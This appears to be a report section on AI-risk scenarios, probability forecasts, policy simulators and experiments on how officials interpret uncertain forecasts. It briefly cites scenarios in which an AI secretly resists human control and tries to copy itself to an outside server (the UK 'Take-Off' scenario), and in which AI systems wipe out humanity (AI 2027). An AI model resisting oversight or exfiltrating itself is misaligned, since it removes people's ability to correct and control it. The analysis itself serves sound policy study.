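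The UK scenarios have no probabilities because the office ruled likelihoods out of scope. They also leave out any new action by the UK government, so that officials can add a policy and discuss what it would change. This makes them useful for testing policies but unsuitable as forecasts of harm. In the earlier set, the office wrote that it was implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030.

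### How officials use them

The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises. Officials can choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there, check a policy against every scenario, or ask how an unexpected shock would affect their plans. One of its example shocks is that government checks on AI systems fail because nobody can evaluate a general-purpose system across all its uses. The exercises can be short. The Environment Agency's *Future of environmental monitoring* (2024) describes a two-hour session that tested environmental monitoring plans against an older set of scenarios about wireless technology.

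England's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 AI scenarios by keeping the three that assume high AI capability and extending them further into the future. It then examined the same topics in all three, including the workforce, patients' experience and equity. To check whether the results were credible, it interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others. The published account describes this process but doesn't mention any decision that changed because of it.

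The department in effect gave the two slower scenarios a probability of zero by dropping them. The exercise then couldn't show, for example, what would happen if the department trained fewer radiologists because it expected AI to read scans, and the AI arrived late. One of the dropped scenarios, Open Frontier, combined slow progress with widespread attacks, which a hospital's security team would want to consider.

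The people who choose a set of scenarios can shape its conclusions in the same way. Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a March 2025 workshop in Ottawa where about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, considered five futures. The organisers chose these to highlight neglected security risks and asked "What if they occurred?" instead of how likely they were. The main recommendation was that governments should prepare for AI that matches or far exceeds human abilities within five years. Three of the five scenarios already included superintelligent AI, so the recommendation isn't independent evidence that such AI is close, though it may still be good advice.

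### The dispute over probabilities

*Preparing for the Age of AI*, from the German institute appliedAI, assigns probabilities to three projections for the next three years: a plateau (5%), continued progress (50%) and acceleration (45%). The institute reached these figures by judgement, after reviewing AI training methods, AI agents, the automation of AI research, and robotics. It gives no ranges, but it lists events that would make it reconsider, such as a major safety incident, and promises to explain any change of more than 5 percentage points.

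Hobbs and colleagues decline to give probabilities because the evidence is too uncertain, and their interviewees had little confidence in their own predictions. The Government Office for Science argues that collecting data or calculating probabilities can't resolve this kind of uncertainty. Probabilities for the office's scenarios also would not have to add up to 100%, because the scenarios can overlap and the world could move from one to another.

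Adding detail to a story also makes it less likely to be right in every respect. A story with six independent features, each with a 50% chance of being right, has a 1 in 64 chance, or about 1.6%, of being right about all of them. An official who saw that story labeled "1.6%" might ignore it, even if its main danger also appeared in dozens of similar stories.

Climate researchers had the same argument in 2001, after the IPCC published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions without probabilities. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist, argued in *Nature* that experts should provide probabilities because policymakers would otherwise have to guess them. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that future emissions depend on human choices and can't have probabilities the way physical quantities do. Both arguments apply to AI. An individual official can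 do little about the speed of AI progress and could use a probability for it, but whether a government joins a safety agreement depends partly on the people reading the forecast.

One example of Schneider's worry is that officials who receive a set of scenarios without probabilities may treat them as equally likely. Their view of the risk then depends on how the scenario writers happened to divide up the future.

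| Scenario set | Progress stalls or slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, counting each scenario equally | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Government Office for Science, counting each equally | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| appliedAI's own estimates | 5% | 50% | 45% |

The categories don't match exactly, and appliedAI looks three years ahead instead of to 2030, but the differences could still change a decision. Suppose a measure costs $2 billion and would save $6 billion if AI progress accelerates and nothing otherwise. It is worth its cost if the probability of acceleration is above a third. An official who weighted the scenarios equally would reject it with either of the first two sets, because acceleration would get a probability of 20% or 25%, though neither the OECD nor the Government Office for Science estimated that probability.

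A report can still convey likelihoods when it leaves out numbers. Cass-Beggs and da Mota set likelihood aside but then call a stall in AI progress unlikely, and readers can't tell whether that means 30% or 1%. The Government Office for Science likewise lists continued growth in AI capability among its key findings.

Publishing probabilities lets people challenge them, and appliedAI's need challenging. Its 45% for acceleration relies partly on public predictions by the heads of AI companies, who have a commercial interest in sounding confident. It gives a plateau only 5%, partly because "no major expert is predicting stagnation", but some of Hobbs and colleagues' interviewees considered a stall plausible. The missing range matters because the $2 billion measure would no longer be worth its cost if the true chance of acceleration were 12 percentage points lower.

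The best compromise is to give probabilities to broad outcomes that don't overlap and that someone can later check, such as ranges for the length of software task AI can complete by 2030. The detailed stories then don't need probabilities. Officials need to know how likely a future is when they divide a budget, but not when they check whether a policy would work in that future. If no expert will estimate the probability, the adviser can print the break-even probability of one in three beside the scenario.

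### Tools with sliders

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about AI progress with two endings. In one, an American company keeps racing a Chinese rival and its AI systems eventually wipe out humanity. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control of the AI. Readers can compare the endings, but they can't vary the story's other assumptions or work out from it how much of the difference is due to slowing down.

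The project's AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, is an interactive tool that estimates when AI will automate programming and then AI research, and how fast it will improve afterwards. Users can change assumptions such as the growth of computing power. The model produces dates and rates of progress, not probabilities of harm. Users could represent a treaty that limits computing power by slowing its growth, but the model has no setting for safeguards against misuse of AI models or for screening DNA orders.

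En-ROADS, a free online simulator from Climate Interactive and the MIT Sloan School of Management, has sliders for policies. A user can tax coal, put a price on carbon, subsidise renewable energy or reduce methane emissions, and the projected global temperature for 2100 changes almost at once. Other sliders change factors that energy ministries don't control, such as population and economic growth.

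| Tool or scenario set | What varies | Can the reader vary a safety measure? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Speed of AI progress | No | AI abilities in 2030 |
| Government Office for Science | Six uncertainties, including security | Only in discussion | Written futures |
| appliedAI | Speed of AI progress | No, though it lists suitable measures | Impacts, with a probability for each speed |
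| AI Futures Model | Assumptions about AI progress | Only indirectly, through computing power | Dates and rates of progress |
| MIT survey of 24 AI risks | Business as usual or mitigations | Yes, but only as one vague bundle | Probabilities of harm |
| En-ROADS | Climate policies, population and economic growth | Yes, for climate | Temperature and other climate outcomes |

The preliminary policy forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's AI Risk Outlook come closest to an En-ROADS for AI. The sliders in En-ROADS would be easy to copy, but the model behind them draws on decades of measurements of energy use and emissions, and nobody has comparable measurements of how a licensing law affects the chance of an AI catastrophe. A similar simulator for AI policy would have to turn a few experts' guesses into smooth curves, and an official might find it as convincing as En-ROADS.

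### Combining two measures

A tool with several switches also has to calculate what happens when a user turns on more than one. Suppose the yearly risk of an AI-enabled epidemic is 1%, and each of two measures would halve it if used alone. The risk with both depends on which epidemics each measure prevents.

If the measures act independently, the second halves the risk left by the first, so a 1% risk falls to 1% × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25%. For example, screening DNA orders might stop half of all attacks, and an early-warning system might contain half of all outbreaks, whatever their source.

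If both measures block the same path, the risk falls only to 0.5%. Suppose half the risk comes from attackers who buy synthetic DNA from companies. Either screening by sellers or a licence for buyers would remove that half, so adding the other would not reduce the risk further. Real measures would be imperfect, so a second check on the same path would usually catch a few attacks that the first missed.

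The measures could also block different paths. If one prevents every attack that uses purchased DNA and the other prevents all the remaining attacks, the risk falls to zero.

| How the two measures relate | Risk with both | Further cut from the second | Yearly value of the second, for a $220 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| They block the same path | 0.5% | None | Nothing |
| They act independently | 0.25% | 0.25 points | $0.55 billion |
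| They block different paths | 0% | 0.5 points | $1.1 billion |

If the second measure costs $400 million a year, it is worth buying in the last two cases but not in the first. With only a separate forecast for each measure, the official can't tell which case applies.

The simplest way to program a set of switches is to multiply the reductions together, but if the measures overlap, the error can grow with every switch. Six independent measures that each halve a 1% risk would cut it to about 0.016%. If all six block the same path, the risk falls only to 0.5%, which is 32 times as high. An official could easily turn on every switch and wrongly conclude that almost no risk remained.

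To avoid this, a survey has to include questions about combinations of measures. Six switches have 64 possible settings, which is too many for most panels, but the baseline, each measure alone and every pair make only 22. A few more questions about larger combinations can then be used to check the tool's calculations. The biosecurity survey's 0.4% covers model safeguards and DNA screening together, so a tool based on it should have one switch for both.

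### Designing the controls

Every slider makes a tool harder to use, so a designer should choose inputs that matter to the decision and don't cause one another. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used these criteria to cut 25 factors to nine for its AI scenarios. It dropped job losses, for example, because they depend largely on how well AI can work alone, which another factor already partly covered. Users who could set both might create an implausible scenario in which AI does nearly all office work but no office workers lose their jobs.

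It also helps to separate inputs the official can choose, such as safety measures, from those the official can't, such as the speed of AI progress. An input needs a slider only if its plausible values could change the decision. For the invented $2 billion measure against a $220 billion disaster, a slider that runs from a 40% cut in risk to a 60% cut adds little, because moving it doesn't change the choice under either the mean or the median forecast. A slider for the yearly risk is much more useful. If the measure halves the risk, it becomes worth its cost at a yearly risk of about 1.8%, and the designer can mark that point on the slider.

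The default value may influence people who never touch the slider. The measure looks too expensive if the tool opens at the median but worthwhile if it opens at the mean. En-ROADS can start from a projection based on existing trends, but forecasters of AI disasters don't agree on a starting risk. The tool could open with all five forecasts visible and prompt the official to pick one or set a weight for each. If it has to open at a single value, it should show the name of the forecaster or average next to that value.

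A slider's limits can exclude plausible futures. On the Government Office for Science's scale, a capability of 1 still means AI systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. The OECD's stalled scenario would therefore fall below the scale, and an official who set a slider to "1" might wrongly think it meant no progress. Each end of a slider needs a description in words. A wide slider also needs a mark where the evidence ends, so that users know when they have gone beyond what the experts considered.

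Some inputs have to change together. In the invented cybercrime model, expected damage is $40 million a year. If better AI raises the number of criminal groups, the attempts each group makes and the chance of success by 50% each, expected damage rises to $135 million. A user who raised only the chance of success would get $60 million. One slider for AI capability should therefore change all three inputs, with their separate values visible underneath.

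Links between inputs can also be wrong. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that more capable AI leads to wider use, but acknowledges that laws, costs or public distrust could prevent this. The tool should let an expert user break such a link, and show a warning when they do.

Designers also have to distinguish impossible combinations from ones they find uninteresting. The five scenarios in CFG's *The future of AI* began as nine yes-or-no factors, which have 512 possible combinations. CFG discarded some as unrealistic, such as an escalating US–China race in which AI doesn't greatly speed up AI research. It also left out worlds where powerful downloadable models exist without large-scale misuse, because it considered them less relevant to policy, though not unlikely. That is reasonable for shortening a report, but a tool that blocked this combination would prevent an official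 from testing whether a ban on such models was necessary.

The range should stay on the screen when an official moves a slider. If the official switches on the measure, the five dots between 0.2% and 10% should move to between 0.1% and 5%, with faint dots and connecting lines showing where they were. Showing only the median falling from 1% to 0.5% would make the result look far more certain.

Chance differences between simulation runs can mislead users. Suppose a tool estimates a 1% risk by simulating 10,000 possible years, and a measure reduces the true risk to 0.9%. If the tool draws new random years each time the user moves the slider, the measure will appear to raise the risk nearly a quarter of the time. Using the same simulated years before and after the change solves this, because the results then differ only by the effect of the measure.

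Results shown side by side need the same axis, period and outcome threshold. En-ROADS plots the user's scenario against the baseline on one graph. An official choosing between two safety measures needs at least four results: neither measure, each one alone, and both. With only "neither" and "both", the official couldn't tell whether one measure produces the whole effect.

The tool should record what the user changes. Six sliders with three settings each allow 729 combinations, so someone who wants a particular answer can probably find settings that produce it. En-ROADS lets users share a link to their settings. A briefing for a minister should give the model version and list every change from the defaults, with the reason for each change and how much reversing it would alter the result.

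### Effects on judgement, learning and decisions

Adding detail to a story can make it seem more likely, even though it can't make it more likely. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested this on 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the US and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the US and the Soviet Union would break off relations that year. The average estimate was 0.14% for the break in relations alone and 0.47% for the break and the invasion together.

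AI scenarios are full of details that make a story more believable but less probable. In the UK's "Take-Off", for example, an AI system secretly resists human control, and the added detail is a leaked memo suggesting that it tried to copy itself to an outside server. Anyone asking officials for a probability should therefore ask about the event alone, without such details, and preferably before the officials read the story.

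Imagining an event can change what people do, as well as the judgements that Tversky and Kahneman measured. In an experiment by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982), some householders heard about the benefits of cable television and others imagined themselves enjoying it. About 47% of those who imagined it later subscribed, compared with 20% of those who heard about the benefits. Subscribing to cable television is very different from regulating AI, but the experiment did measure actual purchases.

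The same weakness can be useful when people are overconfident. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, reported experiments in which business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning*, found that scenario planning made management students less susceptible to how a problem was worded. If it had the same effect on officials, it might reduce some of the distortions that different descriptions of a risk can cause.

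The most relevant evidence on decisions comes from experienced professionals. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2015) asked transport experts to judge investments before and after using scenarios. The experts' opinion of an investment rose or fell with how useful it would be in the scenario they had read. Using several scenarios made them favour more flexible investments but had no consistent effect on their confidence.

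These were recommendations, not actual spending. A flexible choice also isn't always a better one. An AI rule that a government can easily repeal is attractive if it may prove unnecessary, but it may be too weak if the harm would be permanent. The experiment also shows why it matters who picks the scenarios. An official who reads only about runaway AI may come to favour whatever works in that future.

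Evaluations of climate simulators have mostly measured learning and motivation. The largest is of World Climate, a role-play in which players represent countries, negotiate emissions cuts, and enter their offers into C-ROADS, a sister model of En-ROADS, to see how much warming would result. *Combining Role-Play with Interactive Simulation to Motivate Informed Climate Action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 2,042 participants in eight countries before and after the game. Afterwards, participants knew more about climate change, felt more urgency and hope, and were more inclined to act. The gains were just as large among Americans who opposed government regulation of markets.

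The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the simulator from that of the negotiation, the discussion afterwards or an enthusiastic host. Some participants may also have given the answers they thought the organisers wanted. En-ROADS has its own role-play, the Climate Action Simulation, and its developers' initial evaluation likewise relied on participants' self-reports.

These results are hard to apply to AI for a more basic reason. In the World Climate study, people who felt more urgency also became more willing to act, but people who learned more did not. That suits a campaign meant to motivate people, but a decision tool should make officials less willing to pay for measures that don't work. A simulator could make officials care much more about engineered pandemics and still leave them paying for two measures that stop the same attacks.

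## What tests on officials and executives have found

No published experiment appears to have shown officials or executives forecasts of AI harm in different formats and measured what they then believed or chose. The nearest evidence comes from tests on other topics, with climate negotiators, aid officials, civil servants, hospital staff, national security officials and finance chiefs. These people read forecasts or study results as part of their work, so they are better stand-ins for a minister than members of the public are.

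A display can change what people understand, believe and decide, and how confident they are, but one can change without the others. For example, an official may read a range correctly and ignore it, or lose confidence and still make the same choice.

### Messages about AI

In the largest experiment on officials and AI, researchers working with an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and others only described the organisation. The researchers measured interest by counting clicks on links and sign-ups for a webinar. LSE's *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that stories engaged legislators as much as factual information did, and that emails about social effects worked as well as emails about economic competition. The experiment did not test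 what legislators would conclude from a probability with a range.

For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed a general audience of 89 people before and after a Harvard discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or severe disempowerment if its development went on unimpeded. The median answer after the event was 70%. Among attendees who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimate and none raised it.

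The survey had no comparison group, and people had chosen to attend, so the size of these shifts is weak evidence of how officials would react. Short messages may also change views much less than an evening's discussion. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment in which people did not worry much about AI taking their jobs, even when told it could happen soon. The difference between newcomers and experts is more useful, because studies of officials show something similar.

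### Understanding

Hospital staff misread ranges even in a tool built for their own work. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) developed a system that forecasts a ward's care needs and staff absences over the next 30 days, with a 95% prediction interval around each forecast. Nurses and shift planners tried the system while wearing eye-tracking glasses and thinking aloud, and they frequently misinterpreted the intervals. The researchers drew the intervals by hand to suit the test, so a working system's intervals might be easier or harder to read. Still, the staff knew their wards much better than an official will usually know AI.

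Climate policymakers had trouble giving consistent probabilities. In *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference. About half were negotiators, and eight led their countries' delegations. Each policymaker gave probabilities for four ranges of warming by 2100: below 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C and above 4°C. Exactly one of these must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but only 18% of the policymakers' answers did. They had to mark their answers on a scale of set phrases and numbers, which may have made the sum harder to get right. An official who assigns probabilities to four AI scenarios could easily make the same mistake, but a form that shows the running total would catch it.

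Some misreadings come from politics. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, surveyed 2,053 World Bank staff and 825 staff of the UK's Department for International Development. They showed each person a small table of results and asked which of two conclusions it supported. For a fifth of the staff the table was about a skin cream, and for the rest it was about raising the minimum wage. The numbers were the same either way. They were also chosen so that the obvious shortcuts lead to the wrong answer. An invented table about a safety rule for AI companies shows how such a trap works:

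| | Fewer incidents afterwards | More incidents afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Companies under the rule | 200 | 100 |
| Companies not under it | 100 | 20 |

Incidents fell at 67% of the companies under the rule and at 83% of the others. The rule still looks good to anyone who reads only the top row, which shows twice as many improvements as failures, or only the first column, which shows that most of the improvements happened under the rule.

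Banuri and colleagues used the same numbers for the skin cream and the minimum wage, so they could separate poor arithmetic from political bias. Someone who is bad at reading tables will misread both equally often. They found that people's views on income inequality biased how they interpreted the data, even though UK civil servants have a legal duty to be objective and impartial. Officials' opinions about regulating technology companies could well bias how they read evidence about an AI law.

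### Belief: how far policymakers move towards a forecast

After the policymakers in Paris gave their first answers, the interviewers described a future in which world emissions stay roughly constant after 2030. They showed the policymakers the warming that 30 climate models predicted for that future and asked for the four probabilities again. About 19% of the policymakers adopted the forecast almost exactly, 61% moved towards it, and 18% changed none of their answers.

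Most of the changes in the policymakers' answers were small. Bosetti and colleagues measured the distance between each policymaker's four probabilities and the forecast's, on a scale from 0 (identical) to about 1.4 (complete disagreement). After policymakers saw the forecast, the average distance fell from 0.41 to 0.32, or by about a fifth. A policymaker who gave the forecast and their own first view equal weight would have halved the distance.

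Bosetti and colleagues consider adopting the forecast the rational response for anyone who isn't a climate scientist and has no private information about the models. That standard is strict, because thirty models can share an error and a policymaker might sensibly allow for more uncertainty than the spread of the models. But when the researchers later repeated the experiment with European MBA students who were preparing to play negotiators in a simulation, the students gave similar first answers and then moved further toward the forecast, with 25% adopting it almost exactly.

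The researchers suggest three reasons why policymakers moved less:

- They were surer of their first answers, with a median confidence of 5 out of 7, compared with 4 for the students.
- Negotiators may have been reluctant to depart from their country's official position. They stayed further from the forecast than the other policymakers did.
- Some may have answered a different question. They were supposed to take the path of emissions as given, but people who know climate politics may have let their doubts about that path affect their estimates of the warming.

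Doubt that a measure will ever be adopted is a particular danger when officials judge forecasts of its effect. An official who hears "if every country adopted this rule, the risk would fall to 0.4%" may think that no such agreement will ever happen, and so give a higher figure. That figure would then reflect the official's view of world politics as well as of the rule. An adviser can guard against this by first asking how likely the official thinks the agreement is, and then asking what the risk would be if it existed.

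The experiment also compared three ways to draw the forecast. Everyone saw a box that covered 90% of the models' estimates, with a line at the mean. One group saw only the box, another also saw a dot for each model outside it, and the third saw a dot for every model. Policymakers who saw all the dots were about 12 to 19 percentage points more likely than the box-only group to move an answer closer to the forecast, depending on the analysis. Adding dots only for the models outside the box made no difference.

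That is one of the few tests of an interval display on real policymakers, but the result is fragile. It appeared when the researchers measured whether each answer had moved closer to the forecast, but it was not statistically significant on their other measures, such as overall distance from the forecast. The policymakers found the three formats equally credible and the full set of dots only slightly more informative.

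The format made no clear difference to the students. Their number is given as 140 in the preprint's main text, but as 113 in its methods and tables and in the journal version's methods. With 113 students, there were fewer than 40 per format, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

### Belief: good news and wide intervals

How much a new study should change someone's mind depends on how precise the study is and how sure the person already was. If the uncertainty in both follows a bell curve, the share of the distance that the person should move is

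weight = (variance of prior belief) ÷ (variance of prior belief + variance of the study's estimate).

Suppose an official expects a security rule to cut losses from cyberattacks by 20%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so here it is 100. A study then finds a cut of 40%. If the study's standard error is also 10 points, the study's weight is 100 ÷ (100 + 100) = 0.5, and the official should now expect a cut of 30%. If the standard error is 30 points, the weight is 100 ÷ (100 + 900) = 0.1, and the official should expect a cut of only 22%. Someone who ignored the study's confidence interval would reach the same estimate in both cases.

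Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, compared people's judgments with this formula. Their 400 participants came mostly from workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About 21% were policymakers, 40% were practitioners such as aid agency staff, and 39% were researchers. Participants estimated how far two hypothetical programmes, cash payments to families and free school meals, would raise school enrolment from 90%, using sliders to show how likely they thought each size of effect was. Vivalt and Coville then showed them two study results that were, on average, either better or worse than they had expected. The results came with a narrow confidence interval, a wide one or none.

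People gave more weight to results that were better than expected, by an average of 0.17 in the analysis that allowed for some error with the sliders. In a stricter analysis, which kept only weights between 0 and 1, the difference was 0.08 and not statistically significant. Policymakers' typical answers were consistent with reading each result as about half a percentage point better than it was.

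They also paid too little attention to the width of the intervals. Compared with the formula, they overweighted studies with wide intervals by 0.12 more than studies with narrow ones. This finding is weaker than the paper's summary suggests, because it was significant only in the strict analysis, and Vivalt and Coville call the estimate noisy. Only 55% of all the weights were between 0 and 1, where they should nearly always fall, which means many people were either struggling with the sliders or reasoning in some other way.

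Small errors of this kind can add up. Vivalt and Coville simulated a typical participant who reads six studies of a programme. That person would expect an effect of 4.5 percentage points, while the formula gives 4.1, and would be too confident, with a 95% range 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2.

Vivalt and Coville also found, in a warm-up question about temperature, that participants responded more to new data when the display included the interquartile range (the middle half of the values) as well as the confidence interval. Adding the highest and lowest values made little further difference. The researchers don't claim that people who responded more were more accurate, but they suggest the format for audiences that might otherwise ignore bad news.

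Sample sizes conveyed a study's precision better than confidence intervals did, though only in a test on online workers. The 877 participants would pay an average of 22 tokens for the most precise study if they saw its 95% confidence interval and 26 if they saw its sample size. For the least precise study, they would pay 17 and 15. Someone following the formula would have paid 40 for the most precise study and 5 for the least, so people responded far too little to precision in either format. They would also pay more for the same study when it came with a 99% interval instead of a 95% one, although the wider interval contains no extra information.

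Copying this format for a panel's forecast would be a mistake, because a larger panel only gives a better estimate of what forecasters think. A caption such as "based on 500 experts" might lead an official to trust a forecast of catastrophe far more than the evidence justifies.

### Confidence

Rollwagen and colleagues found that showing nurses and planners the intervals reduced their confidence in their decisions. Lower confidence is the right response to an uncertain forecast, so the drop is not a reason for an adviser to hide the range. It is more worrying that staff often misread the intervals, because their confidence may have fallen for the wrong reason. The researchers also tested short explanations of the AI system's scheduling advice. Staff liked them, but the explanations had no significant effect on confidence or on whether staff accepted the advice.

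Many officials start out too confident. In Vivalt and Coville's study, policymakers expected larger effects from the programmes than researchers did and were more certain of their estimates, although they said they knew less about the programmes. The policymakers' best guesses were spread out much like the results of 36 studies of cash payments, but each person allowed for only a narrow part of that spread. An adviser who asks one official for a range will probably get a narrower one than the evidence supports, and can get a fairer picture by asking several.

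The best-known evidence on executives comes from *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013), which collected more than 13,300 stock market forecasts from chief financial officers over ten years. The executives gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the market's return, but the return fell inside them only 36% of the time. If their central forecasts were right on average and the errors followed a bell curve, the ranges would have needed to be about 2.7 times as wide to contain the return 80% of the time. Executives who were overconfident about the market also tended to be overconfident about their own companies, and those companies invested and borrowed more. This is a correlation, so overconfidence may not have caused the extra investment or borrowing.

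Friedman's *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* analyses more than 60,000 judgements by security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners, and finds that the officials were overwhelmingly overconfident. Two minutes of training reduced their overconfidence, and training that short could fit into a ministerial briefing.

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with national security professionals. Estimating probabilities in numbers instead of words made the professionals more overconfident, especially those who were least accurate. This is a reason to be careful with tools that ask officials to set a probability on a slider, but a much weaker reason to avoid showing them someone else's numerical forecast.

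### Decisions

In the same experiments, professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions than those who received words, and more open to gathering further information. This is evidence against the worry, often raised by critics of numerical forecasts, that false precision will make leaders reckless. It is less clear whether the effect would favour AI regulation, because officials might disagree about whether restricting a new technology is risky or cautious.

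The strongest evidence that officials respond to a range comes from an experiment with real money. Vivalt and Coville asked 308 participants to divide funds between cash payments, school meals and further research, and told them that one randomly chosen person's division would be carried out. All participants saw real results for both programmes, but the researchers varied which studies of cash payments they saw.

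| Change in the results shown for cash payments | Change in share for cash payments | Change in share for research |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated effects 1 percentage point larger | Up 7.1 points | No clear change |
| Confidence intervals of ±5 points instead of ±2 | Down 8.4 points | Up 5.7 points |

These shifts are large, given that cash payments received 36% of the money on average and research received 29%. People who underweighted intervals when revising their beliefs still gave less money to a programme with uncertain results. Vivalt and Coville estimate very roughly that the fall would have been 14.5 points if people had read the wide intervals correctly. Participants could also move the money to research, which is worth more when results are uncertain. An official who can only accept or reject an AI safety measure may reject it because the range is wide, even when a pilot study would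 be the better choice.

Another experiment found a difference between kinds of official. Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024), in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, asked 172 policymakers and practitioners to choose repeatedly between two hypothetical education programmes. The programmes differed in their estimated effect, the width of the confidence interval, the method and location of the study, and whether a local expert recommended them. The researchers could then calculate how large an effect people would give up to get each of the other features. Vivalt (2025), in *The Evidence-to-Policy Pipeline*, gives revised figures for the 156 workshop participants:

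| Feature of the programme | Effect that policymakers would give up | Effect that practitioners would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Interval of ±1 point instead of ±10 | 1.2 points (not significant) | 5.1 points |
| A local expert's recommendation | 5.0 points | 2.0 points |
| A study from the same country, not another region | 5.8 points | 7.6 points |

The estimated effect of a narrow interval on policymakers has a 95% confidence interval of about −3 to 5.5 points, which is too wide to show that they ignored the narrow interval. The choices were also hypothetical. In the 2024 analysis, practitioners seemed to care mainly about whether the interval excluded zero, much as people in the power shut-off experiments checked whether a band crossed the danger line.

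A local expert's recommendation seems to have mattered more to policymakers than precision did, although the evidence for each figure is fairly weak. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* similarly advises campaigners to cite the 2023 statement on extinction risk by Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads, because a claim made without such backing leaves the burden of proof on the campaigner. This advice comes from a campaign group's experience rather than a test, but if it is right, officials may judge a forecast by the names attached to it and pay little attention to the range.

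Banuri and colleagues found that World Bank and UK staff responded differently to risk when a survey described the same outcomes as losses instead of gains. Suppose an AI-enabled attack would kill 300 people. One measure would certainly save 100 of them, and another has a one-in-three chance of saving all 300. People usually prefer the certain option when they read "100 will be saved" and the gamble when they read "200 will die". A briefing can include both descriptions.

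In a further experiment by Banuri and colleagues, having professionals deliberate together appeared to reduce some of the biases. A group that agrees from the start may gain less. Banuri and colleagues cite evidence that judges vote more ideologically on panels whose members share their politics. A minister who wants a second opinion on a forecast should therefore ask someone likely to disagree.

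### Professionals and everyone else

Studies conflict on whether officials change their minds less than other people. In Paris, policymakers were about 20 percentage points less likely than students to move an answer towards the forecast. In Vivalt and Coville's study, policymakers gave new results about as much weight as online workers did, while practitioners and researchers gave them less weight.

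Knowledge and confidence explain part of this. Vivalt and Coville found that people who knew a type of programme well usually changed their views less, as they should under the formula if their beliefs rest on good evidence. The climate negotiators worked on warming professionally, and many had a national position to defend, whereas Vivalt and Coville's policymakers said they knew little about the programmes. In the Harvard audience, too, newcomers changed their views most. So an official's job title probably matters less than whether the official already has a firm view or has taken a public position.

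Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference between policymakers, practitioners, researchers and online workers in how much they favoured good news or neglected intervals. The study included only about 84 policymakers, so it could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the result agrees with the wind experiments described earlier, in which grid operators were more cautious than the public but relied on the same visual cues. Mistakes that are common among the public are therefore worth guarding against in briefings for officials. But a format that helps the public may not help officials, and the dots in Paris helped officials but not others.

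There is also less evidence about senior decision-makers. Most of the policymakers Vivalt and Coville studied were programme officers and mid-level staff. The researchers defend this choice by arguing that senior people often lack time to read research and rely on briefings from such staff. If so, a minister may receive a forecast of AI harm only as a staff member has interpreted it.

### Applying the findings to AI harm

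In the Paris experiment, an answer counted as better if it moved towards the climate models' forecast. For AI harm, there may be no single forecast to move towards. An official might put the yearly risk of the invented $220 billion disaster at 2%, then lower it to 1.2% after seeing the five forecasts, which have a median of 1% and a mean of 2.94%. The new estimate is closer to the median but further from the mean, so whether it counts as an improvement depends on which one the researcher uses. The revision also changes the decision, because a $2 billion measure that halves the risk is worth its cost at 2% but not at 1.2%.

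The formula for weighing a study has a similar problem. It needs an interval that measures how close the estimate is likely to be to the truth, and the confidence interval of the median doesn't measure that. In the earlier example of 500 forecasters, that interval had zero width. An official who used it as the margin of error in the formula would give the panel a weight of 1 and discard every other source of information, which would do more damage than ignoring the interval's width.

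Some experiments avoid these problems because researchers can identify errors without knowing the true answer. If people read identical numbers differently under different headings, or give probabilities that add up to 130%, they have made a mistake whatever the real risk is. These findings should carry over to AI more easily than those that depend on an accepted forecast or a known outcome.

| Finding | What the researchers compared answers with | Likely to hold for AI harm? |
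|---|---|---|
| Political views affect how professionals read data | The same numbers under another heading | Yes, wherever officials already have strong views on regulation |
| Describing outcomes as losses changes choices | The same outcomes described as gains | Yes |
| Staff misread 95% intervals | What the interval means | Yes, and a range of forecasters' opinions may be harder to read |
| Executives' own ranges are too narrow | Later stock market returns | Probably, but only forecasts of measurable harms can confirm it |
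| Officials give good news more weight | A formula based on their own prior beliefs | Probably for trials of a safety measure; unknown for forecasts of catastrophe |
| Policymakers stay near their first beliefs | Thirty climate models | Uncertain, and staying put may be reasonable when forecasters disagree |
| Showing every model's estimate moves policymakers | Thirty climate models | Uncertain, because forecasts of AI harm are much further apart |

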